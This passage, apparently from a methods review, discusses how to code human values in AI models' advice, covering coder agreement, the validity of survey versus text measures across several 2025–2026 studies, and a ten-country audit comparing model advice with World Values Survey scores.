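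The gap between the coders does not bias a comparison between models if both coders rate every reply. If the first coder rates one model and the second coder rates another, the gap will make the second model look a full point more collectivist than it would if the same coder had rated both. If the coders split the replies, each should therefore get a random share from every model and country.

Agreement between coders is difficult to measure when the replies are in several languages. In the nine-language collection of news articles and manifestos that Scharfbillig and colleagues described, a separate team annotated each language under shared guidelines. According to *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, the teams marked a value in only 30% of the French and English sentences but in 86% of the Hebrew ones. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the texts, but the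 teams clearly had different habits. High agreement within each team would not have revealed this. A researcher could have every team label the same set of translated replies to see how far their standards differ.

### Two labels each for 1,000 Russian texts

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and models agree on Schwartz's ten values in short Russian texts. One text says that people have to study and gain knowledge on their own, which the researchers count as self-direction.

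The researchers started with 70,649 texts, most of them about sensitive topics or from a collection of inappropriate messages. One model labelled the texts with Schwartz's values, and a second model relabelled 43,165 of them. The two models chose the same value for 14,516 texts, about a third of those they both labelled. For each value, the researchers took the 100 texts with the highest scores, limiting how many could come from any one source.

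Twelve annotators then received a guide with definitions and examples, which they could consult throughout. Two of them independently labelled each text with the most prominent of the ten values, and they chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. With ten roughly equally common values, chance agreement is about 10%, so kappa is about (0.624 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.58, which matches the reported 0.582.

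Both annotators chose the models' label for 611 texts, exactly one did for 339, and neither did for 50. Chetvergov and colleagues emphasise that at least one annotator chose the label in 95% of cases. This test is lenient because two annotators who disagree have two chances to match the label. The 62.4% figure better indicates how often a second coder would confirm the first one's work.

Agreement could be lower for ordinary advice, because two models had already agreed on every text in this sample and the researchers picked the highest-scoring examples. However, the annotators had to choose exactly one value, so they counted as disagreeing if both saw security and conformity in a text but ranked them differently. Letting advice coders record several values would avoid this problem.

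The researchers also had 20 models label the texts. The models' first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and the reference label was among their top three choices 89.2% of the time. Of the 6,153 wrong first choices, 50.9% were neighbours of the reference value on Schwartz's circle. If each model's wrong labels had been shuffled, only 24.4% would have been neighbours.

Many of the confusions ran mainly in one direction:

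| Values confused | First value labelled as second | Second value labelled as first |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism and benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity and security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition and conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation and hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Errors that run in one direction don't cancel out, even in a large sample. For example, the models often coded concern for everyone as care for particular people. Overall, their labels overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0 points. A researcher who relied on them to code advice might conclude that an assistant was more open to change than it was. A table of which labels the coders confused, and in which direction, is therefore worth publishing along with a kappa.

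These are the models' errors, and the human annotators may have confused different values. The models also had a harder task because they saw only the names of the values, not their definitions.

### Agreement in other studies

Three further studies asked people to find Schwartz's values in everyday language. *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) used posts from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) had anthropologists, economists and investment specialists pick out the main values in two-hour interviews with people in China. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) had Americans rate from 0 to 6 how strongly posts from X (formerly Twitter) expressed each of the nineteen values.

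The table lists these alongside the Russian texts, the arguments from Kiesel and colleagues, and the comparison of American, Chinese and Indian advice. The figures for specific values in VKontakte posts are simple averages of the ten reported kappas.

| Task | Coders | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of advice to a friend, in three countries | 2 | One of three styles | Cohen's kappa 0.88 and 0.82 for the two dilemmas |
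| 1,000 Russian texts (Chetvergov and colleagues) | 2 per text, from 12 | One of ten values | Cohen's kappa 0.58 |
| VKontakte posts, any value (Milkova and Rudnev) | 3 experts; 3 crowdworkers | Yes or no | Fleiss's kappa 0.53; 0.44 |
| VKontakte posts, one value at a time (Milkova and Rudnev) | 3 experts | Yes or no | Fleiss's kappa 0.30 on average, from 0.09 to 0.53 |
| VKontakte posts, all ten values (Milkova and Rudnev) | 3 other experts | Any number of ten values | Fleiss's kappa 0.49 on average, from 0.27 to 0.75 |
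| 5,270 arguments (Kiesel and colleagues) | 3 crowdworkers each | Yes or no for each of 54 values | Krippendorff's alpha 0.49 on average |
| 12 interviews (Kostina and colleagues) | 6 experts | Top three of ten values | Krippendorff's alpha 0.39 |
| 5,211 posts from X (Epstein and colleagues) | Median of 6 per post, from 1,079 | 0 to 6 for each of 19 values | Rank correlation 0.20 on average |

Coders agreed much more on the style of advice than on its values. Style depends largely on wording, such as "you must" or "it is your choice", while coders usually have to infer values. This is another reason to code concrete appeals first and interpret them later.

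The figures aren't directly comparable, and the 0.20 for posts from X is particularly easy to misread. Epstein and colleagues call their measure extremely conservative. If two raters each find one value in a post, but different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other seventeen are absent. If neither finds any value, they agree perfectly, but their correlation is undefined, so the average excludes the pair.

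Milkova and Rudnev report an overall kappa of 0.60 when experts could assign any of the ten values, but the ten separate kappas average 0.49. Pooling the values probably raises the figure because some values are much more common than others, and coders get credit for knowing that. Conformity had the lowest kappa in both of their tests, at 0.09 and 0.27. The overall figure does not show that the experts could barely agree on conformity, which is one of the values a study of family advice most needs.

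Comparable figures for people coding text with Hofstede's or Triandis's categories are hard to find. Negru and colleagues' scorers differed by an average of 1.20 points on individualism, on a scale with the scores −2, −1, 1 and 2. Two people who used those four scores at random and equally often would differ by an average of 1.75, so the scorers did better than chance, but not by a large margin. Triandis and Gelfand wrote 50 situations for their types and had to drop 14 as too ambiguous. A study that codes advice with either framework has to measure its own coders' agreement rather than assume it is good.

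### A poor codebook or several reasonable readings?

Modest agreement can mean that the rules are vague or the coders careless, which calls for a better codebook. It can also mean that the text supports more than one reading, and that may not be fixable.

There is good evidence that the coding method affects agreement. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between their annotators to the difficulty of coding 54 values at once, and say that annotators sometimes confused values despite the descriptions. The annotators took an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds per argument, or about three seconds per value, and much higher agreement would be surprising at that speed.

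But coding fewer values at a time doesn't always improve agreement. Milkova and Rudnev found the lowest agreement when experts considered only one value, possibly because an expert who is asked only about universalism can't answer that benevolence fits better. Average agreement was 0.30 in that setup and 0.49 when other experts, coding different posts, could choose among all ten values. Merging the ten values into Schwartz's four groups raised it to 0.56, so some of the disagreement was between values in the same group.

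Epstein and colleagues favour the other explanation. One post in their study was about how not all disabilities are visible. The raters all agreed that it strongly expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read it as a reminder to be humble when judging strangers. For eight of the nineteen values, how much raters cared about the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post. The researchers conclude that many posts have no single correct label, and they built a model to predict each person's own reading.

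But a rater's own values can also bias their judgments. If someone who prizes achievement sees ambition everywhere, that reading isn't necessarily worth preserving. The raters also had little training. They practised on four artificial posts and then had to judge only two of another four correctly to continue. Coders with a detailed codebook and several rounds of practice might agree more than these raters did.

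The interviews are better evidence that experts will still disagree somewhat, because all six coders were specialists. Kostina and colleagues argue that people often express values indirectly or only in part. But the experts also had to reduce two hours of conversation to three values, and two of them could easily have noticed the same five and ranked them differently. The sample of 12 interviews is also very small.

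The Russian texts allow a rough test of whether unclear wording caused most of the disagreement between annotators. If it did, the models should have struggled with the same texts as the people. The models matched the reference label for 70.6% of the texts where both annotators had chosen that label, compared with about 65% of the rest. The difference is small, so much of the disagreement may have come from the annotators' own habits or slips. The test isn't conclusive, because the models worked without definitions and had difficulties of their own.

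In a study of advice, the researcher can investigate disagreements more directly by having each coder relabel some replies a few weeks later. If a coder contradicts her own earlier labels as often as she contradicts her colleague's, the rules are probably too vague. If she is consistent but keeps differing from her colleague, they have two stable interpretations. The researcher can also ask both coders to underline the words on which they based each label. A coder who overlooked a sentence needs more training, but if both underline the same words and interpret them differently, they may have found a real ambiguity.

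"Agree on how you will help them" could be coded as caring or dependability, and the ambiguity is probably real. A rule to choose caring unless the reply mentions a promise or a duty would raise kappa, but it wouldn't make the sentence any clearer. Conry-Murray and colleagues warn that such default rules can inflate agreement and reduce validity. Researchers may do better to allow both labels, or to keep each coder's labels and check whether the study's conclusion depends on whose they use.

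That check can be reassuring even when kappa is low. In the worked example, each coder found a collectivist reason in 8% of replies, so both would report the same rate for the model. But only four of the eight replies each coder marked were also marked by the other.

### Agreeing on the wrong construct

High agreement doesn't prove that a code measures what its name suggests. Coders who marked every mention of parents as collectivist would have a kappa close to 1, but they would mostly be measuring whether the user's question mentioned parents.

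Research on websites has a similar problem. Researchers often treat product safety information as a sign of uncertainty avoidance. In *Cultural congruence of Websites*, Vyncke, Van Hove and Brengman note that car websites probably have more of it than fashion websites, even in the same country. Two coders could therefore agree on every page and still be measuring differences between industries rather than cultures. To avoid this, Vyncke and colleagues compared 61 national websites of one company, Honda Cars. They found that the sites broadly matched national culture on all of Hofstede's original dimensions, including uncertainty avoidance. Eight earlier studies they cite had not found uncertainty avoidance reflected in websites.

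Coders can also agree on a wrong reading. Kiesel and colleagues required all their annotators to be in the United States, even for the arguments from Africa, China and India, and they acknowledge that people from one culture may misread the values in a text from another. If three Americans misread an Indian argument in the same way, they will agree perfectly. A team coding advice to users in several countries should include coders who know those countries well.

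Agreement between repeated runs of one model is especially weak evidence of accuracy, because the model can make the same mistake every time. When Milkova and Rudnev had ChatGPT judge three times whether posts expressed any value, its runs agreed with a kappa of 0.95, compared with 0.53 among the experts. But a majority of the experts saw a value in only 56% of the posts ChatGPT marked as expressing one, and it often mistook advertising and stock inspirational phrases for values. Crowdworkers had a kappa of only 0.44, yet they matched the experts as well as ChatGPT did on a measure that combines missed posts and wrongly marked ones.

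Similarly, two of the four models in the interview study were more consistent across different prompts than the six experts were with one another (alphas of 0.55 and 0.54, against 0.39). Yet all four models applied the security code much more often than the experts did.

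## Testing whether text codes measure what the surveys measure

Suppose coders find that a model's advice often appeals to benevolence. If the benevolence code measures the same thing as the PVQ's benevolence items, the model should also score high on benevolence when it answers the PVQ. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity. To test it, a researcher measures the same people or models by both survey and text, and checks whether the scores match. She also needs to check that the text score for benevolence matches the survey's benevolence score better than it matches the survey's conformity score. If it doesn't, the code may just reflect general niceness.

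Nearly all the evidence concerns Schwartz's values, which, unlike Hofstede's dimensions, apply to individuals. The closest evidence for Triandis's types comes from comparing students' choices in everyday situations with how strongly they agreed with survey statements.

### Agreement across people and within one person

Researchers calculate agreement between survey and text scores in two ways, which can give opposite results. They can check whether the people who score higher on a value in the survey also score higher on it in their writing. Or they can calculate a profile correlation, which measures how closely the order of one person's values in the survey matches their order in her writing. In this invented example, the text score is the share of a person's writing samples that support the value.

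| Person | Benevolence, survey | Benevolence, text | Power, survey | Power, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 30% | 2.0 | 4% |
| B | 5.2 | 40% | 2.4 | 3% |
| C | 4.8 | 50% | 2.8 | 2% |

All three people put benevolence above power in both the survey and the text codes, so each person's two profiles agree. But A has the highest survey score for benevolence and the lowest text score for it, and across the three people the correlation between survey and text scores is −1 for both values.

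Most people rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so one person's survey profile will resemble almost anyone's text profile. To correct for this, researchers subtract the group's average profile from each person's before correlating, so that the correlation measures only agreement about how that person differs from the group.

Studies of AI models mostly report profile correlations, because eight or ten models are too few to compare one value at a time. The profiles are also short, so with ten values, a single model's rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant.

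### The ceiling on a correlation

A measure's reliability is how closely it agrees with itself when someone repeats it, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect agreement. Two unreliable measures can't correlate highly even if they measure exactly the same thing:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the survey × reliability of the text score)

If the text score has a reliability of 0.50 and the survey 0.74, the ceiling on their correlation is √(0.50 × 0.74) = √0.37 = 0.61. A researcher who observes a correlation of 0.31 should compare it with 0.61 instead of 1. Dividing 0.31 by 0.61 gives 0.51, an estimate of what the correlation would be without measurement error.

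Good agreement between coders doesn't guarantee a reliable text score. Two coders can agree on every label and still get a different profile from the next batch of dilemmas, because the topics have changed. More replies help. If scores from two single replies correlate at r, the average of k replies has this reliability:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose r is only 0.05, because the dilemma mostly determines which values come up. Nineteen replies then give a reliability of 0.50 and 100 give 0.84, so increasing the number of replies from 19 to 100 raises the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.79. To estimate reliability from the data, a researcher can split the dilemmas into two random halves, score each half and correlate the results.

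The ceiling allows only for random error, not for a coder who makes the same mistake every time.

### People's writing and their survey answers

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives. The participants also wrote about what they had done in the past week and completed the Schwartz Value Survey. The researchers used software to find words that tended to occur in the same essays, rather than starting from Schwartz's categories. This gave 16 themes, such as honesty, work and religious faith. A person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

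Some themes matched the survey in plausible ways. For example, people who wrote more about religion scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction. But a theme and a value typically shared only 1 to 4% of their variance, and about half of the themes shared less than 1% with any value.

Boyd and colleagues argue that the essays were the better measure, because the essay themes predicted 14 of 27 themes in the accounts of the past week, while the survey values predicted six. But the comparison favours the essays, since the same people wrote both texts in the same session and the researchers scored both with the same kind of word count. Someone who likes to write about church will probably mention it in both texts.

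One of the paper's own examples shows how fragile word counts can be. A participant with an unremarkable survey score for achievement wrote an 84-word essay in which four words, or 4.76%, counted as work words, against an average of 1.10%. Two of the four seem to be "best", which is on the list of work words, in the phrases "I try my best to maintain a positive attitude" and "hoping for the best".

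In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (2020), Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues started from Schwartz's theory instead. Experts sorted words into his ten values, and the researchers kept the 1,068 that also tended to occur together in real texts. A word counts towards a value whether the writer is for or against it, so both "safe" and "dangerous" count towards security. They applied the dictionary to Boyd and colleagues' essays and to the Facebook posts of 1,339 people who had taken the same survey.

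In the essays, seven of the ten values correlated significantly with their survey counterparts, at between .12 and .31. In the Facebook posts, six did, at between .10 and .16. Power, security and conformity did not correlate significantly in either, which is a problem for coding family advice, where security and conformity come up often. Benevolence words in the essays correlated with the survey's benevolence score, but more strongly with its conformity score. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that people are expected to write about kindness and discouraged from writing about power, so kind words can be a sign of conforming.

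They also calculated profile correlations and compared them with figures from an earlier study in which people close to a participant described her values.

| Source of the second profile | Overall agreement with the survey | Distinctive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Values essays | .41 | .20 |
| Facebook posts | .33 | .10 |
| Someone close to the person | .80 | .66 |

Half or more of the apparent agreement in the texts came from the average profile that everyone shares. A friend's description lost much less.

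Unreliable scores account for some of the weakness. When the researchers applied the dictionary to bloggers' posts from two successive years, centred scores for the same blogger correlated at only .32 on average. If the survey's reliability is 0.70, the highest correlation to expect between text and survey scores is √(0.32 × 0.70), or about 0.47. The best result in the essays (.31) is two-thirds of that. This is a rough comparison, because the bloggers were not the essay writers and wrote about whatever they liked. Within a single text, the words for each value occurred together very consistently (.94 on average), and using that figure as the reliability would raise the limit to 0.81. The retest figure is more relevant for describing a writer's lasting values.

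Trained coders with signed codes might do better than word lists. But even the essays, in which people were asked to describe their values, agreed only modestly with the survey. Advice is less direct evidence of values because it is about someone else's problem.

### Values inferred from a month of chats

A language model can use context that a word list misses. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat with a companion bot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. They sent an average of 159 messages over about three and a half weeks, on subjects such as work, friends and video games. They also completed the 57-item version of the PVQ. A language model then used each person's chats to predict their answers to the same 57 questions.

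The two sets of answers correlated at about .58. The model matched the person's answer exactly in 30.1% of cases and came within one point in 63.6%. Two random answers on the six-point scale would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, so the model did better than guessing, but not by a large margin.

The .58 is hard to interpret without a control. A model given no information about a participant could still predict that she cares more about her friends than about dominating people. Comparing each person's inferred profile with other participants' surveys would show how much of the agreement was specific to that person. Even so, when participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, five of the 20 preferred the chart inferred from the chats to the one based on their survey answers. One of them realised that she had misread some of the survey questions.

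The model's errors are useful for anyone writing a codebook. It tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. It also treated a value's absence from the chats as evidence that the participant didn't care about it. One participant had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject hadn't come up. When he read the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. Researchers make the same mistake as the model when they convert an "absent" code into a low score during analysis.

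### Questionnaire answers and choices in dilemmas

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the PVQ with choices in situations much closer to requests for advice. They took 3,000 posts from Reddit forums about careers, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote possible actions for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers turned these into questions with four options, each expressing a different value. A profile is the share of choices that went to each value.

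Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered the scenario questions and the 40-item PVQ. Fifty-five Americans also took the PVQ and answered about 110 of the scenario questions each, and the researchers kept the data from the 47 who passed the attention checks. PVQ scores and scenario choices correlated at 0.41 for people and 0.32 on average for models.

The figures don't show that models are less consistent than people. The human figure seems to compare the group's average PVQ profile with its average choices, which leaves only ten data points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.83. It is also little evidence of whether any one person's choices matched their own survey.

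The participants weren't always consistent either. When they saw the same scenario again with its options in a different order, they repeated their choice 69.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A profile based on more than 100 choices is more reliable than any one choice, but some of the gap between survey and scenarios is probably ordinary inconsistency.

More strangely, the average human choices correlated at 0.99 with the models', and the models' choices correlated with one another at 0.99 to 1.00. Huang and colleagues interpret this as models matching people's values, but it could also mean that some options were better advice. An action written to express hedonism may be a poor answer to a question about debt, and most sensible people and models will avoid it however much they value pleasure. If so, the choices partly measure how attractive GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 made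 each option.

### Questionnaire answers and the probability of replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. They compared the models' results on the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ with how likely the models were to write certain replies to real questions.

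The replies came from an existing dataset of 104 questions, some put to chatbots and some to Reddit or an advice column, with five possible replies to each. 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counts as an achievement reply, for example, if these ratings correlated at .30 or higher with people's achievement scores. Song and colleagues calculated the log-probability of each reply, a measure of how likely the model is to produce exactly that text, and averaged it over the replies for each value.

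The models therefore didn't write advice for anyone to code. Song and colleagues chose fixed replies because they consider labels for open-ended text too error-prone. To check that the replies were plausible, they mixed the five fixed replies to each question with ten that the model had written. The most probable of the five typically ranked fourth among the 15.

The two PVQ versions ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The reply probabilities correlated at only 0.31 with the longer version and 0.28 with the shorter one. With the longer version, correlations for individual models ranged from −0.08 for one Qwen 3 model to 0.72 for the larger Qwen 2.5 model, the only one of the eight to pass the 0.65 needed for significance.

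Noise in the reply scores could explain this gap. If the PVQ has a reliability of 0.74, two measures of exactly the same thing would correlate at 0.31 only if the reply scores had a reliability of about 0.13. Another of their results makes a reliability that low believable. On the 40-item PVQ, the value an item belonged to explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with the 23% expected by chance. For the replies, it explained about 4%, exactly what chance would produce. If achievement replies have no more in common than a random set of replies, their average is unlikely to be a good measure of achievement.

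People's ratings of the same replies did show some grouping by value (8.4%, against 2.3% by chance), so the dataset is of some use. People's PVQ answers also helped to predict which replies they identified with, even for participants whose data the researchers hadn't used to link replies to values. The probabilities the models gave the replies didn't show this pattern. Longer replies are less probable whatever they recommend, which could have hidden the pattern, but the gap between questionnaires and replies remained when the researchers corrected for length.

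### Can models tell what a question measures?

Song and colleagues suspected that the questionnaires make it obvious what they measure. They showed seven of the models each item with a definition of a value or personality trait and asked whether the item measured it. The score combined missed and false matches, with 1 being perfect. The models averaged 0.69 and 0.72 on the two PVQ versions, but 0.09 on the dataset's questions and replies.

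A model can answer three items about tradition alike because the items are obviously related, even if it has no tendency to recommend tradition. To test this, the researchers reworded the 40-item PVQ and a 44-item personality questionnaire to make their purpose less obvious. In the personality questionnaire, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps talking after others have run out of things to say.

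| Questionnaire | Variation explained by construct, original wording | Reworded | Models in which it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 49% | 24% | 8 of 8 |
| PVQ | 53% | 43% | 5 of 8 |

The effect is clear for personality but not for values, where the drop wasn't statistically significant (p = .078). The test was also weaker for values, because the rewording changed how recognisable the items were much less for the PVQ than for the personality questionnaire. Four pairs of models were also compared before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With the original PVQ items, the value explained 42% of the variation before tuning and 61% after it. With the reworded items, it stayed at about 45%. Assistants seem to have learned to answer consistently when they can recognise what the question is about.

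Another test is relevant to studies that tell a model to answer as someone from a particular country. Song and colleagues gave seven models personas such as a man, a left-wing person or someone over 80, then compared how each persona shifted the models' values with real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. Their similarity score, which is 1 when the shifts have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.60 for the longer PVQ, 0.47 for the shorter one and −0.03 for the models' text replies. For a persona aged 20 to 39, the longer PVQ scored 0.95 and the replies −0.26. The researchers didn't test nationalities, but a model that answers a questionnaire like a typical Korean may still give different advice from a typical Korean.

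### Ratings, choices and free answers

The team that had people label 1,000 Russian texts also ran the largest comparison of formats. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, used 5,144 situations from four existing collections, with topics from everyday family problems to the deployment of AI systems. They tested 35 configurations of open-weight models, 15 of them without instruction tuning. Each configuration did four things:

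- answered the 40-item PVQ
- rated possible responses to each situation one at a time
- chose between pairs of responses, with each pair shown in both orders
- wrote its own short answer without seeing any options

An automatic scorer assigned Schwartz values to the prepared responses and to the models' own answers. The researchers then compared each model's ranking of the ten values across formats.

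| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| PVQ and free answers | 0.04 |

The first three figures are medians over 17 configurations, and the last has a sample size of 14. The profiles agreed less when the tasks differed more. The top two values for the model GLM-4.7 were stimulation and benevolence in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its free answers.

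The 0.73 probably overstates the agreement between ratings and choices, because both profiles depend on the values the scorer assigned to the same prepared responses. If the scorer wrongly labelled one as benevolent, both profiles contain the error. The free answers are new texts, so the scorer's errors on them are different.

Chetvergov and colleagues treat the comparison of profiles as exploratory, because no configuration had enough scorable text in all four collections to meet the standard they had set in advance. The main scorer found no value at all in almost half of the free answers. They therefore compared it with four alternatives, two of which differ from it in nearly every respect:

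| Scorer | Free answers with any value | Free answers with several values |
|---|---|---|
| Main scorer (ValueLlama) | 53% | 26% |
| A classifier reading the whole answer | 97% | 13% |
| A model trained on Value FULCRA | 97% | 96% |

The main scorer and the FULCRA model each gave the same top value as a sentence-by-sentence classifier less than a third of the time. The result depends on which model scores the text, as Wu and Piper also found.

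The researchers also had people label 200 of the free answers, three times each. The labels agreed only moderately on which values were present (Fleiss's kappa of 0.415). The FULCRA model came closest to the majority, but the researchers could make that comparison for only 91 answers.

### Why the scores disagree

The low correlations could mean that models have no stable values, that text scores are too noisy, or that surveys and dilemmas call for different things. Differences in how the studies assigned values to behaviour help in choosing between these explanations.

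| Compared with the PVQ | How the behaviour got its values | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Choices by people (Huang and colleagues) | Models wrote each option for a value | 0.41 |
| Choices by models (Huang and colleagues) | Models wrote each option for a value | 0.32 |
| Probability of fixed replies (Song and colleagues) | Correlations with people's survey scores | 0.31 |
| Free answers (Chetvergov and colleagues) | An automatic scorer read the text | 0.04 |

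Noisy text scoring probably explains much of the difference between 0.04 and the other figures. It can't explain why the correlations in the other studies were also low, because nobody had to interpret the models' text in those studies.

Models don't seem to behave at random. When Huang and colleagues reworded their prompts five ways, the choice profiles varied by only 2.5% on average, compared with 9.3% for the PVQ. In the STONIC study, models that later had to choose between their own free answer and the prepared ones strongly preferred their own in all 17 configurations with enough data. The median was 0.79 on a scale from −1 (never choosing their own) to 1 (always choosing it). Ratings also predicted choices in 10 of 17 configurations by the researchers' strict standard. But a model can handle each dilemma consistently without giving a value such as achievement the same weight in all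 of them. Song and colleagues found that replies for the same value had little in common, which suggests that this is often the case.

The best contrary evidence comes from an older paper, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024). Moore, Deshpande and Yang asked models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and used Llama 3 to judge whether each open-ended answer was for or against. They found the models relatively consistent across the two formats, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

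Moore and colleagues also report that large models were at least as consistent as people. They tested 84 people on related questions and 81 on paraphrases of the same question. But neither group answered in both multiple-choice and free-text formats, so the study doesn't show whether models are as consistent as people when the format changes.

Their result is compatible with the low correlations above. A model that answers yes to "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" can easily take the same position in an essay because the question is the same. Moving from a PVQ portrait to a dilemma changes the question as well as the format. In the STONIC study, keeping the situation the same increased agreement slightly. The values in a model's ratings resembled those in its free answer to the same situation more than those in its answer to another situation from the same collection. The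 difference was positive in all 18 configurations with usable data, but the median was only 0.07 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

The answer format can change the results even when the question stays the same. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 WVS questions to four small open models, asking either for a bare score or for reasoning followed by a score. He measured each model's average squared distance from American respondents, with answers rescaled to a 0–1 range. When he sampled many answers, asking for reasoning before the score reduced the distance for a Mistral model from 0.041 to 0.022 but raised it for EuroLLM from 0.059 to 0.125. For comparison, the distance is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians.

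Libovický also looked at which answers go together within a population. For example, people who want religion to play a bigger role may also tend to want mothers of young children to stay at home. These patterns differed by 0.64 to 0.95 on his measure between any two of the countries he compared, and by 1.17 to 2.13 between the models and the United States. The Mistral model came closest to Americans' average answers when it reasoned first, but its patterns then differed more from theirs (1.62) than when it gave only scores (1.17). Matching a survey's averages therefore doesn't show that the answers reflect the same underlying values.

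Differences between the tasks are the most plausible main explanation for the gap, with noise making it look larger. In a PVQ portrait, respondents rate how much they resemble a person who cares about security. In a dilemma, they decide what to do about a job offer, where security may conflict with something else or hardly matter. People show a gap as well, as Dang and colleagues' Vietnamese respondents did, and nobody concludes from it that people have no values.

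### A test for coded advice

None of these studies had human coders apply a full codebook to a model's free-form advice and then compared the codes with the model's PVQ answers. The STONIC study came closest, but it used automatic scorers for nearly all of the text.

A good test would start with people, because their survey scores have decades of research behind them. The researcher could have about 200 people complete the PVQ and write advice on 20 or more dilemmas, including one like the shop example. Coders who haven't seen the surveys would then label the advice. A sample of about 194 has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .20 for a value. If the text measure of a value doesn't correlate with people's survey scores, as with power, security and conformity in the dictionary study, researchers shouldn't use the survey's name for what coders find in a model's replies.

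For models, a researcher would need two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) and two random halves of the dilemmas to check each method's consistency before comparing the methods. She should first subtract the average profile of all the models, because most models rate benevolence high and power low.

| Agreement between the two halves of the advice | Agreement between advice and PVQ | Likely meaning |
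|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Too few replies, poor coding, or no stable pattern in the advice |
| High | Low | The advice has a stable pattern, but the PVQ doesn't measure it |
| High | High | The code and the PVQ probably measure something in common |

If agreement is low both within the advice and with the PVQ, a second set of labels for the same replies will help to separate poor coding from unstable advice. On present evidence, a large, carefully coded study is quite likely to find high agreement within the advice but low agreement with the PVQ. The codes would still describe the advice accurately, so the researcher could report that a model appealed to security in 30% of its replies, but not that it "values security" in the sense that a PVQ respondent does.

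## Comparing coded advice with national survey scores

A coder might find that an assistant appealed to the user's own wishes in 60% of its replies. Many readers also want to know whether the assistant is more individualist than the people it advises, which requires a comparable figure for those people. National surveys measured something else on a different scale, so their scores are not directly comparable with the assistant's.

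### An audit in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three. In one dilemma, which resembles the shop example, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, but their ageing parents need regular support. Others concern an arranged marriage, a husband who wants his wife to give up her career, and a manager who has made a bad decision.

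For nine countries, the models received each dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. An English version without the sentence served as the American baseline. This gave 840 replies (9 × 3 × 10 × 3, plus 30 for the United States).

Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored every reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores. Each dilemma had an "anchor", the country's average answer to one World Values Survey question, converted to the same five-point scale. The gap is the reply's score minus the anchor, so a positive gap is supposed to mean the advice is more individualist than the country.

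The average gap was +0.76. The table shows the averages for each country, recalculated from the published scores and anchors. Small differences from the published gaps are due to rounding.

| Country | Advice | Survey anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
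| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata reports that the gap is largest for Nigeria and India, but Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India.

The anchors also vary much more than the advice. Leaving out India, the advice scores range only from 3.65 to 4.23, while the anchors range from 2.05 to 4.11. A country's gap therefore depends mostly on its anchor. Advice to Japanese users scored 3.68, on the individualist side of the scale and almost the same as advice to Mexican and Chinese users. It counts as too collectivist only because Japan has the highest anchor. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models hold an outdated stereotype of Japan. That may be true, and Kharchenko and colleagues suspected the same of older models,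 but the evidence here depends on Japan's anchor being accurate.

### What the judges were working from

No human coded any of the replies. The judges' prompt contained the reply and the user's country but not the dilemma. Good practice is to show coders the question and hide the country.

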